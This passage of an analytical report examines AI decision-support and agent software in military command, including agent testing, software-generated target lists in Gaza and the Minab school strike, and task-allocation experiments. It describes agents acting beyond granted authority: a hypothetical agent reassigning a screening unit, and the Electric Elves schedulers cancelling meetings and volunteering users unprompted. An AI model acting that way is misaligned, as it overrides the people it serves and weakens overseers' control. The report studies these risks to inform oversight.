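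One tool's mistakes can carry over into the next because the tools are linked. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time, their errors were independent and nobody corrected them, the whole chain would be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). According to Henley in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official account, the second tool ranks capabilities for each task, and the third builds a full plan around the top match before working down the list. A capability that the second tool ranks too low may therefore not get a full plan before time runs out.

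One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task the week before and could now do five or six in that time, though the team had also had an extra week's practice. The crews also served as expert evaluators, while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. Working this way helps developers build a useful tool, but it is a poor way to get an independent evaluation. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, though early trends matched the previous experiments.

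He also said that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber attack but is supposed to prepare the options for a general, as a good staff officer would. Ohlund wants computers to do that work and present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". A plan might combine a bomber, a jamming satellite and a cyber attack in under a minute, yet still need approval from several commanders. If one refuses, the rest of the plan may no longer work.

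This arrangement protects each commander's authority but could also put pressure on it. If a cyber commander receives a finished plan that depends on a cyber attack, instead of being asked what cyber forces could contribute, refusing means ruining someone else's plan, perhaps with only minutes left to make a new one. The software could reduce this pressure by always including an option that works without the requested capability.

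Another DASH took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, says that software assessed the runs in real time, comparing those with the companies' tools to those without. That is the right comparison, but the account gives no results. The experiment also used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. Ohlund said crews would increasingly face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A single validity score will be less useful for such problems, because a workable plan can still be the one the enemy expects.

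### Testing software that acts on its own

In June 2026 the Pentagon went beyond experiments and launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options, but leaves people to select targets. The Pentagon promised to test the system rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence such tests could justify. The paper covers AI agents, which can pursue a goal, choose information sources, use tools and remember earlier work without step-by-step instructions.

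Researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, interviewed about a dozen experts, and identified eight assumptions behind established tests that hold less well for agents. One assumption is that testers can sort a system's behaviour into classes and try one example from each. This works for a calculator, where a tester who has checked 2 + 3 can reasonably skip 2 + 4.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could fail in a headquarters. An agent tracks the state of a force and proposes moving units. It suggests transferring a maintenance unit from one support area to another, which is harmless. It also suggests reassigning the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack, which would leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester might put them in one class, check only the first, and pass the agent.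 The paper's main concern is that results like this can satisfy the testing process without justifying conclusions about how the system will behave in use.

Richard and colleagues point out that agents exercise whatever authority their tools give them, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted it. In this example, an agent with tools to send reassignments directly could move the screening unit in the same way as the maintenance unit. Human staff may also have access to systems they aren't supposed to use for certain purposes, but they usually know that moving a screening unit just before an attack needs a commander's decision. Somebody has to write that limit down for an agent.

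A separate program could check each action against fixed rules before the agent can carry it out. For example, a rule might allow only the commander to move a unit protecting the main force on the day of an attack. This would work well for the screening unit, but someone has to foresee the danger first, and the building managers who had to list limits for cooling software found that very difficult. A simpler safeguard is to let the agent draft reassignments but give it no tool to send them. Safety then depends on the people who approve the drafts, and their review has the problems described above.

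Other examples in the paper are directly relevant to the Air Force's results. Two staffs could give the same problem to the same agent and get different plans without either making a mistake, so testers need to know how much the results vary from run to run. Separate agents could also each write a sound part of a plan but make different assumptions about where the forces will be. MASH may be less prone to this because its tools share structured data, whereas the paper mainly concerns agents that exchange ordinary sentences. But tools that use the same data format can still make different assumptions.

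A harder case is an agent that reorders priorities during a campaign. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent, from control, which adjusts to events, and they count reordering priorities as control. The agent may have changed the order because of new intelligence or because it misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the new list would look the same either way. DASH 2's software also ranked options by intent and circumstances, so a crew would have had to ask why an option had moved as well as whether it could work.

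They also warn that a high approval rate is ambiguous, because the rate rises both when the software improves and when approving becomes a habit. They recommend measuring how often people reject recommendations and recording why. That would help, as long as nobody holds a rejection against the officer who made it.

The paper didn't test any real system, and its scenarios are hypothetical. It relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It also doesn't address how to test whether people can supervise an agent, because that would require experiments with human subjects. Its case for narrower claims is still convincing. An experiment can show that a tool drafts workable refuelling plans for a particular kind of mission without showing that the tool is safe to use in a headquarters.

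### Deciding which tasks agents may do alone

US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, decides task by task whether an agent may work without human intervention. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, explained the process at a conference covered by Ceder for Military Times. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may continue a task on its own. When Eubank spoke, a person was still in the loop for all the agents' work. Each agent had the same work role as a human, and the agent teams checked in with the human team every day.

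A board makes the transfer of authority deliberate, whereas frequent advice can become an instruction without anyone deciding that it should. A board also gives investigators someone to question if an agent later causes harm. But the board's decision depends on the quality of its evidence, and an agent that remembers past work may behave differently months after approval. The board could set conditions under which test evidence expires and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty, as Richard and colleagues suggest.

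The speed of the work also makes daily supervision harder. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, each daily check-in would have to cover about three months of an officer's work. The staff would have to choose what to look at, as reviewers in Las Vegas did, and might reasonably use another program to help.

### Whether headquarters should shrink

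If software can draft plans in a minute, a headquarters may need fewer people to draft them. War on the Rocks makes a qualified case for smaller staffs. Large staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information in a battle. Each specialist section handles part of it, but every new section must coordinate with the others. A headquarters with ten sections has 45 pairs of sections to keep consistent, while one with six has 15. A smaller headquarters also needs less equipment, emits fewer radio signals and can move more easily, which makes it harder for enemy drones and missiles to find.

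The article recommends cutting mainly the people who collect data and assemble briefings, and keeping the experienced officers who can question a plan. Those officers would move from building the analysis to questioning it, which the article acknowledges is a fundamentally different task.

It also gives strong reasons for caution. Officers may trust polished plans that they did not build and cannot easily check. An enemy could exploit that trust without hacking anything, by setting out decoys and sending false signals for the software to analyse. A small staff has fewer people to take over if a section chief is killed or a network fails. A staff that always plans with software may also forget how to plan without it.

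The most difficult objection is that junior staff learn what a realistic plan looks like by doing much of the work the article would cut, so it is unclear where experienced officers would come from. Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators' skills applies here too. A headquarters could shrink successfully for ten years and then run out of people able to challenge its software. It could delay this by having junior officers regularly plan without the software, but that would use some of the time the software saves.

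War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters to pilot different staff designs. This would be more useful than another comparison of planning speeds, especially if a smaller staff had to work with a broken network and false intelligence. The pilot should include a full-sized staff using the same software, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a better result came from the software or from having fewer people.

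## Target lists produced by software: Gaza from 2023 and Iran in 2026

Israel and the United States have both used software to draw up lists of targets in war. Israeli officers have worked through lists of people and buildings in Gaza since 2023. In February 2026, American staff preparing to attack Iran worked through a list that included a primary school in Minab, and the strike on the school killed more than 150 people. Both militaries say that people make the decisions, but neither has published enough to show how much those people knew about each target.

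### From sensor data to a strike

The American military calls the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". Analysts detect a possible target, and staff nominate it for a list. Others verify that it is military. Lawyers and commanders then consider whether an attack would be legal, including by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A commander approves the strike and a crew carries it out.

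The table shows where software was used. The Iran column follows the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and the Gaza column combines several accounts, parts of which the Israeli military disputes.

| Step | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software searches phone data, satellite images and other surveillance | The Maven system combines more than 150 data inputs |
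| Nomination | Lavender lists people; the Gospel lists buildings | Maven recommends targets |
| Verification | An analyst, in some cases for about 20 seconds | Staff, some of whom expected Maven to flag old intelligence |
| Legal review | Commanders, with software estimating how many civilians have left an area | Lawyers, by normal practice; civilian-harm specialists did not review the school |
| Approval | An officer | A commander |
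| Attack | Aircraft, sometimes after software reports that the person is at home | Two Tomahawk cruise missiles |

Software has taken over much of the first two steps. It also makes the list longer, which puts pressure on the later steps. A former Israeli military leader told the NZ Herald that image recognition could do a week's work in 30 minutes. Analysts still need as long as before to check what it finds, unless they do less checking.

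### What officers said about Lavender and the Gospel

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said that in the first weeks the Lavender software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army gave officers general approval to adopt these lists, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or check why the software had picked someone. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male.

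The officers also said the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90 per cent of them accurate. If the same error rate held for everyone on the list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army did not attack everyone the software marked, so this figure is not a count of people killed by mistake. The true error rate could be higher or lower, depending on what the unit counted as a militant.

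The 20-second check that a target was male would have caught few of these errors. One of the officers, identified as "B.", told the magazine that most mistakes happened because a suspect had passed his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", Common Dreams reported.

A lack of time alone does not explain why the army checked so little. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, or a little over seven weeks for 100 analysts working 50 hours a week. Commanders may have thought that too slow in the first weeks of a war, but most of the people targeted were at home when the army attacked them and were not about to fire on anyone.

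Human Rights Watch (2024) describes how a tool of this type works, drawing partly on a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer. Programmers give the software data about people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and data about a larger population whose status nobody has confirmed. The software looks for what the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the suspects. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

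A person could score higher by sharing a chat group with a suspect, or by changing phones or addresses often. In a war, many civilians do both. There is also no confirmed group of civilians to train the method on, so it can't be trained directly to distinguish a militant from his neighbour or cousin. Lowering the score threshold leads to more mistakes, as it does with an alarm.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* cites seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services as saying the software could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than before. According to the NZ Herald, an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets (OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to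 find targets in Gaza* (2023)). The military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

Much of the destruction followed from human decisions. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army called power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit these mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The sources also said commanders had become willing to accept hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one senior Hamas commander, up from dozens previously. Better software would not have changed either policy, though it could have helped the army carry them out faster.

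Software also affected how many civilians the army thought were present. Human Rights Watch describes a system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone locations to estimate how much of the population had left each one. Officers said this informed what they could attack and with which weapons. But Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, and such a system can't distinguish a family whose phones have run out of power from one that has left.

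### What the Israeli military disputes

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it does not use AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

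Most of the IDF's statement and the six officers' accounts could both be true, because the IDF described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The Überlingen crew also did something their manual prohibited.

The two accounts conflict over whether the software predicts who is a militant, and the IDF's denial that it does is hard to accept. In February 2023, before the war, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

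The evidence about what happened to particular people is weaker. The sources are anonymous, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used each tool or how it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them, but concludes that the army seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy. No public evidence traces any wrongly chosen target from its score through an analyst's review to a strike.

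### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

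The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone with access to the images can confirm these details, which are the best-documented part of the case.

Almost all public information about the software comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's report and other outlets have repeated it, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

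According to these officials, an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

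The officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

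The officials also blamed staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each review took half an hour, ten specialists working 50 hours a week would need a week to review 1,000 targets, and one specialist would need ten weeks. The team's review was not mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the mistake.

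### Whether software contributed

The wrong classification was already in a human-maintained database before Maven recommended the target. A list drawn up by hand from the same records could also have included the school. In 1999, long before such software, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty location data and databases that still listed the embassy at its old address.

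Software can contribute to a disaster even if it did not cause the original error, by making people less likely to find the error. The officials allege that this happened. Preparing a list by hand takes hours, during which somebody may look at a photograph and notice a football pitch. Faster preparation leaves less time for this, and staff who think the program checks for old records also have less reason to look. Both effects are plausible, and the second is a familiar form of automation bias.

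The officials' account lacks the details that would settle Maven's role in the strike: which part of the system recommended the site, what the screen showed about the age of the intelligence, and whether anybody opened a recent image before approving the strike. It also includes no comparison between the school and targets that staff chose without Maven. On present evidence, old data clearly contributed to the error, and Maven probably made it harder to catch, but nobody has shown that the school would have survived if staff hadn't used Maven.

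No public evidence suggests that the software ordered the attack. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

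The Pentagon began investigating the school strike in March. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike.

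Witnesses made a broader criticism to Congress on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Both wars support this criticism, although the hurry had a different cause than in 2003, when Patriot missile crews thought they were under attack. The school had been visible from space for years, and the American government chose the date of the attack and the number of targets.

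### The duty to verify and the commander's liability

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as binding on every state under customary law.

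"Feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew under fire can do less than a planner with weeks to prepare. It is less clear how far a government may rely on limits it created itself, such as a short deadline or a small staff. The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

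The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but press accounts differ on which one. EconoTimes quotes the crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in a passage that also covers a second American strike. The difference matters because a commander who believed the school was a base can argue that he never meant to attack a civilian object. A charge of indiscriminate attack depends more on how the attackers chose and checked their target.

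A commander may also be criminally liable for crimes committed by subordinates. In outline, the commander must have had effective control over them, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. This rule stops officers from avoiding blame by leaving crimes to others.

The rule that commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes doesn't work well for a program. Software can produce a wrong name, but it has no intent and so can't commit a crime. Nobody can punish it either. A court could instead treat the program as a weapon and judge only the commander's decision to use it. But commanders know what an ordinary bomb is aimed at, while a commander who uses a list with a 10 per cent error rate knows that some of the people on it are probably civilians, but not which ones.

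The duty to verify fits better because it applies to the people who plan and decide, whatever tools they use. Its weakness is that software can do most of the planning before any of them sees the result. An analyst who compares Maven's recommendation with the database it came from is only checking that the program copied the record correctly. To verify the target, the analyst needs independent evidence, such as a recent photograph.

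The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it can owe compensation. This avoids having to find someone with the necessary intent, but the state still has to admit the violation or face a body that can rule on it. The UN mission's report is not binding.

### Why Directive 3000.09 does not cover target lists

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 update and calls its definition the most common one. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over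 the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

These rules don't cover software that only recommends targets, because it is not a weapon system. Maven can help select a target but doesn't engage it, while a Tomahawk engages a target that people have given it. The strike at Minab could therefore comply with the directive even if software shaped the choice of target and nobody checked that choice properly. A military could avoid the stricter reviews by having an officer approve targets from the list before a missile is fired, however little time the officer has to check them.

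The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress. Extending it to all decision-support software would be too broad, since that could include mapping software. A narrower rule could cover programs that nominate or rank targets, and require the Pentagon to test how often people catch the programs' mistakes.

### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

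Both militaries say that a person approves every strike, which is the most familiar safeguard. In Gaza, according to the officers, approval could mean confirming that the target was a man, and one of them called himself "a stamp of approval". At Minab, someone apparently approved a strike on a school without knowing it was a school. The safeguard could still work if the rules specified what the approver must see, such as an image from the past month and the reason the target was nominated. This would reduce the number of strikes per day, which a military under time pressure may not accept.

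Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" of increasingly autonomous machines, in place of "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in these debates. They think approving each action is the wrong model, and argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their proposal adapts mission command, which many Western armies use to direct people. A commander states the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, assigns roles, and monitors what happens. The commander keeps authority over the operation, but subordinates decide how to achieve its purpose without needing approval for each step.

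The proposal describes busy headquarters more realistically, but it depends heavily on the limits commanders set, as Gaza shows. By the officers' account, commanders there exercised authority beforehand by approving the use of Lavender's lists, setting its threshold and deciding how many civilian deaths to accept. If that account is right, the results were terrible. The proposal would at least direct an investigator to the people who made those decisions.

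At Minab, a limit such as "do not attack schools" would have achieved nothing, because the database listed the site as a military facility. Mission command allows for faulty orders by expecting subordinates to use their initiative. A lieutenant sent to attack a base who finds children playing there should stop and report it. Some of the staff seem to have expected something similar from Maven, but nobody had established that it was capable of this. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A ban on any target whose record nobody had checked against a recent image would have been more useful, since software can enforce that without having to identify a school.

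Another view is that responsibility moves to the people who design such systems and authorise their use. Human Rights Watch says the systems' owners, developers and users ultimately bear responsibility for how militaries use them. This view suits Gaza well, where somebody accepted a 90 per cent accuracy rate and so decided more cases than any analyst spending 20 seconds on each could. At Minab, the relevant people would include those who left the 2019 warning in a separate system, those who cut the civilian-harm team, and those who told or failed to tell staff what Maven checked.

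But this view can spread responsibility so widely that nobody answers for the strike. Palantir points to the government's data, and an officer could point to Palantir's software. The duty to verify should stay with whoever plans and approves the attack. The designers and authorisers should also have duties, such as publishing error rates within the military and stating what the software does not check. Philosophers debate gaps in responsibility more broadly, but much of the gap at Minab seems to come from poor record-keeping and unclear contracts, which institutions know how to fix.

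Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some inconsistencies. The function could prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but staff who already expected Maven to catch old intelligence will probably rely on it more now. The Pentagon needs to measure how many bad records the function misses and tell the officers who approve strikes.

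## Experiments in which software assigns a team's tasks or decides when to ask

In an experiment, researchers can rerun a situation with authority divided differently, which they cannot do with real events such as the Überlingen collision or the strike on Minab, though the stakes are much lower. In a disaster game on a British campus, a planning program sent people to their tasks. Headquarters only watched at first, but later approved each assignment. In a Californian research office, programs arranged meetings for their users, and the researchers had to work out when a program should decide for itself and when it should ask.

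### A planning program in a disaster game

AtomicOrchid is an outdoor game played with smartphones. An imaginary explosion has released a radioactive cloud, which spreads across a real area 400 metres square. Players run to "targets", such as casualties, and carry them to a safe zone before the cloud arrives. Each player has a role, and each target needs a particular pair of roles (a casualty needs a medic and a firefighter), so players have to keep forming new pairs. They lose health near the cloud and can "die". Headquarters sees the whole cloud on a screen, while players see only the radiation reading where they are standing.

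The planning program tracks the players, predicts how the cloud will move, and looks for the pairings that will rescue the most targets with the least travel. It sends each pair an instruction, which either player can reject. If one does, the program rules out that task for that player and plans again.

*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn et al., 2015) reports one session without the program and two with it. Each session had eight new players, most of them students, and a member of the research team ran headquarters. Players rescued 8 of the 16 targets without the program, and 12 and 11 with it. Their average health at the end was 40 out of 100 in the session without the program, where one player died in the game, and 91 and 72 in the sessions with it.

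Three sessions are too few to rule out luck or a fitter group of students, but how the rescues came about is more informative. In the unaided session, headquarters sent 43 messages assigning tasks. Players followed ten of them and completed only two of those tasks. They made the other six rescues on their own initiative. With the program, 21 of the 23 rescues followed one of its instructions.

The comparison between the human commander and the software was unfair because they gave instructions through different channels. The commander typed into a chat channel that players had to read while running. The software's instructions appeared on a separate tab that showed the partner, target and direction, with buttons to accept or reject. A commander with the same tab might have done much better.

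The program also changed the commander's job. Headquarters sent 122 messages in the unaided session and about 60 in each of the others, and most of its remaining instructions directed players around the radiation. Headquarters could still correct the program. In one case, the program calculated that the radiation cloud would reach a target before the players could. The commander sent them anyway, and they rescued the target because they ran faster than the program assumed.

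### Which instructions the players refused

Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, looked more closely at how players responded to the program. Their counts match those from the two sessions above, so the papers almost certainly describe the same games and don't independently confirm each other. The program sent 51 instructions, and the last row of the table is the number left after subtracting the two groups that Fischer and colleagues counted.

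| Instruction | Number | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| New task for a pair already together | 23 | 91% |
| New partner after finishing a task | 10 | 50% |
| Change in the middle of a task | 18 | 22% |

Distance mattered too. Partners were 12 metres apart on average when players accepted an instruction, and 86 metres apart when they rejected one.

In one exchange, two players were walking to a target when one of them received two new instructions within six seconds, each with a different partner. "Do they know we are already on the task?" his companion asked. They argued about whether to ignore the program, and then the first player set off to find his new partner. The other had no task, so he followed. Another pair agreed to ignore the program altogether after it tried to interrupt them.

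The new plans may well have been the shortest on the map, but the program's model did not include the time people lose when they argue, look for someone on the far side of a lake, or abandon a half-finished job. Fischer and colleagues call this the social cost of re-forming teams. Airline pilots also complied best with collision-avoidance orders that matched what the aircraft was already doing, so this pattern isn't limited to students playing a game.

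Each rejection also made the program replan for everyone, so a pair who insisted on staying together could cause another pair's task to change, and nobody told the second pair why. Fischer and colleagues suggest showing players how a rejection will affect others before they reject a task. This would help players who refuse out of habit, but it could also put pressure on someone who has a good reason to refuse.

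The players sometimes received conflicting instructions from headquarters and the program, a mild version of the Überlingen crew's problem. Headquarters suggested that one player go to target 10, and four seconds later the program assigned her target 16. When a teammate proposed target 10, she replied, "Mine is 16." Over the two sessions, players carried out only 5 of headquarters' 16 task instructions.

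Fischer and colleagues describe headquarters as "on the loop", but headquarters had less authority than the term usually implies. It could watch every assignment and send messages about it, but had no button to stop one.

### When headquarters had to approve each assignment

For the second trial, the researchers gave headquarters that control. An operator requested a plan, edited it if necessary, and approved it before the players saw it. The operator could also tell the program to leave a particular pair alone when it replanned.

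| | Headquarters watched | Headquarters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Rejected | 11 | 1 |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Players accepted far more of the assignments than in the first trial but rescued about the same share of the targets. Acceptance rose partly because headquarters changed 11 of the program's 45 proposals, including some that would have interrupted people. But the players also had less authority. In the first trial, a rejection forced the program to find an alternative, whereas now it was only a request that headquarters could overrule. People may reject fewer instructions simply because rejecting them achieves less.

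The difference in completion rates between the two trials reflects how often plans changed after players received them more than how good the plans were. In the first trial, the program withdrew 20 assignments when it replanned. In the second, headquarters cancelled five assignments and overrode another five, which together made up 10 of the 11 that players didn't complete.

Fischer and colleagues report that the differences in acceptance and completion are statistically significant, but their test treats every assignment as an independent observation. All the assignments came from four sessions, and one pair's reluctance could account for several refusals. They also improved the players' phone display between the trials, and they acknowledge that this change and differences between the groups may have affected the results.

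The trial suggests that human approval need not slow a team down much, since the share of targets rescued barely changed, but the new approval screen required an extra person at headquarters.

The operators used their authority both well and badly. In one case the program proposed a new task for two players who were already on their way to a target, because they hadn't both pressed "accept" and it counted them as available. The operator noticed where they were heading, told the program to keep them on their current task, and asked for a new plan, and the players never knew about the problem.

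In another session, an operator called the program's first plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud, explaining that "we should get the far ones first". Headquarters later had to cancel two of these assignments, and two players died. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the program could simulate an edited plan and warn the operator of likely problems. The French utility EDF tried something similar with nuclear procedure software that checked operators' answers.

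At other times operators approved assignments quickly and without discussion, which split up pairs unnecessarily. Operators showed signs of automation bias within a half-hour game, even though their main job was to check the plan.

### How far the results apply to real teams

The players in the first trial received £15 for up to two hours, including the briefing and a short training session. They ran and screamed, so the time pressure felt real, but nobody had to answer to an employer or a court for ignoring an instruction. The researchers assigned roles at random, and no player in the field outranked another. Real fire crews are more used to taking orders than a group of students, which would make them more likely to accept the software's instructions, but they are also more attached to their teammates, which would make them less likely to. A fire service therefore can't use the 47 per cent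 acceptance rate to predict how its own crews would respond.

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, studied a similar problem in manufacturing, using human-only teams as well as teams with robots. In an earlier version of the work, they tested whether giving workers some authority over task allocation would best combine efficiency with a willingness to work alongside robots. They reported that an autonomous robot could outperform a worker. Efficiency and willingness should be measured separately, because people may refuse a plan that looks efficient, as the students did.

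### The scheduler that cancelled the wrong meetings

In the disaster game, the researchers fixed in advance who would approve an assignment. A program can also decide each time whether to ask anyone. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe Electric Elves, a system their own research group at the University of Southern California used in 2000. Each member of the group had a program named Friday that could postpone or cancel meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, and order lunch.

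Friday most often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but might not answer, and the other attendees had to wait in the meantime.

The first version learned from each user's past choices what to decide and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and so did the user's colleagues. The researchers then added a time limit, after which Friday would decide by itself if it had heard nothing for five minutes. This worked better at first, but once the system was running around the clock it went badly wrong:

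- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

When a question went unanswered past the time limit, the program made the decision itself, though it often wasn't good enough to do so. The researchers needed a way to determine when letting the program decide was worth the risk.

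### When to decide, ask or wait

Scerri and colleagues call a plan for passing a decision between people and software a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H is the human, A is the software agent, and D is a change to the team's arrangements, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A, the rule that had failed in the office, means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the software decide.

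The model compares strategies using the quality of each party's likely decision, the probability that the person will answer at each moment, the harm that delay does to the team, and the harm that a change of plan causes and prevents. A decision's value is its quality minus the harm done by the delay before it. The model averages this value over all the times at which the decision might come.

Suppose a person's decision is worth 10 points and the software's is worth 6. Each minute of delay costs 1 point. The person will answer after either one minute or six, with equal chance. If the software decides at once, the result is worth 6. If it asks and waits for as long as it takes, the average is:

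½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (10 − 6) = 6.5

If it asks but decides by itself when the first minute passes without an answer, the average is:

½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (6 − 1) = 7

The software can do even better if it can change the team's plans. Suppose it can postpone the meeting after the first silent minute, which loses 2 points but lets it wait another five minutes without losing more. The late answer is then worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and the average rises to 8.

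The last column of the table shows the same calculation for software whose decisions are worth only 2, perhaps because the meeting is with the division director.

| Strategy | Software's decision worth 6 | Software's decision worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 | 2 |
| Ask and wait | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then decide after one minute | 7 | 5 |
| Ask, then postpone after one minute and keep waiting | 8 | 8 |

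A time limit is better than waiting when the software's decision is worth more than 5, as with the better software, and does harm when it is worth less, as with the worse software. The five-minute rule could therefore be sensible for a routine chat but disastrous for an important meeting.

The time limit also works in this example because silence helps predict how much longer the person will take. Someone who hasn't answered after one minute will certainly take another five. Suppose instead that the person is equally likely to answer in any minute, however long they have already been silent, and takes 3.5 minutes on average, as before. After ten minutes without an answer, the team has already lost 10 points, whatever the software does next. Waiting is still worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, compared with 6 if the software decides, so it should keep waiting.

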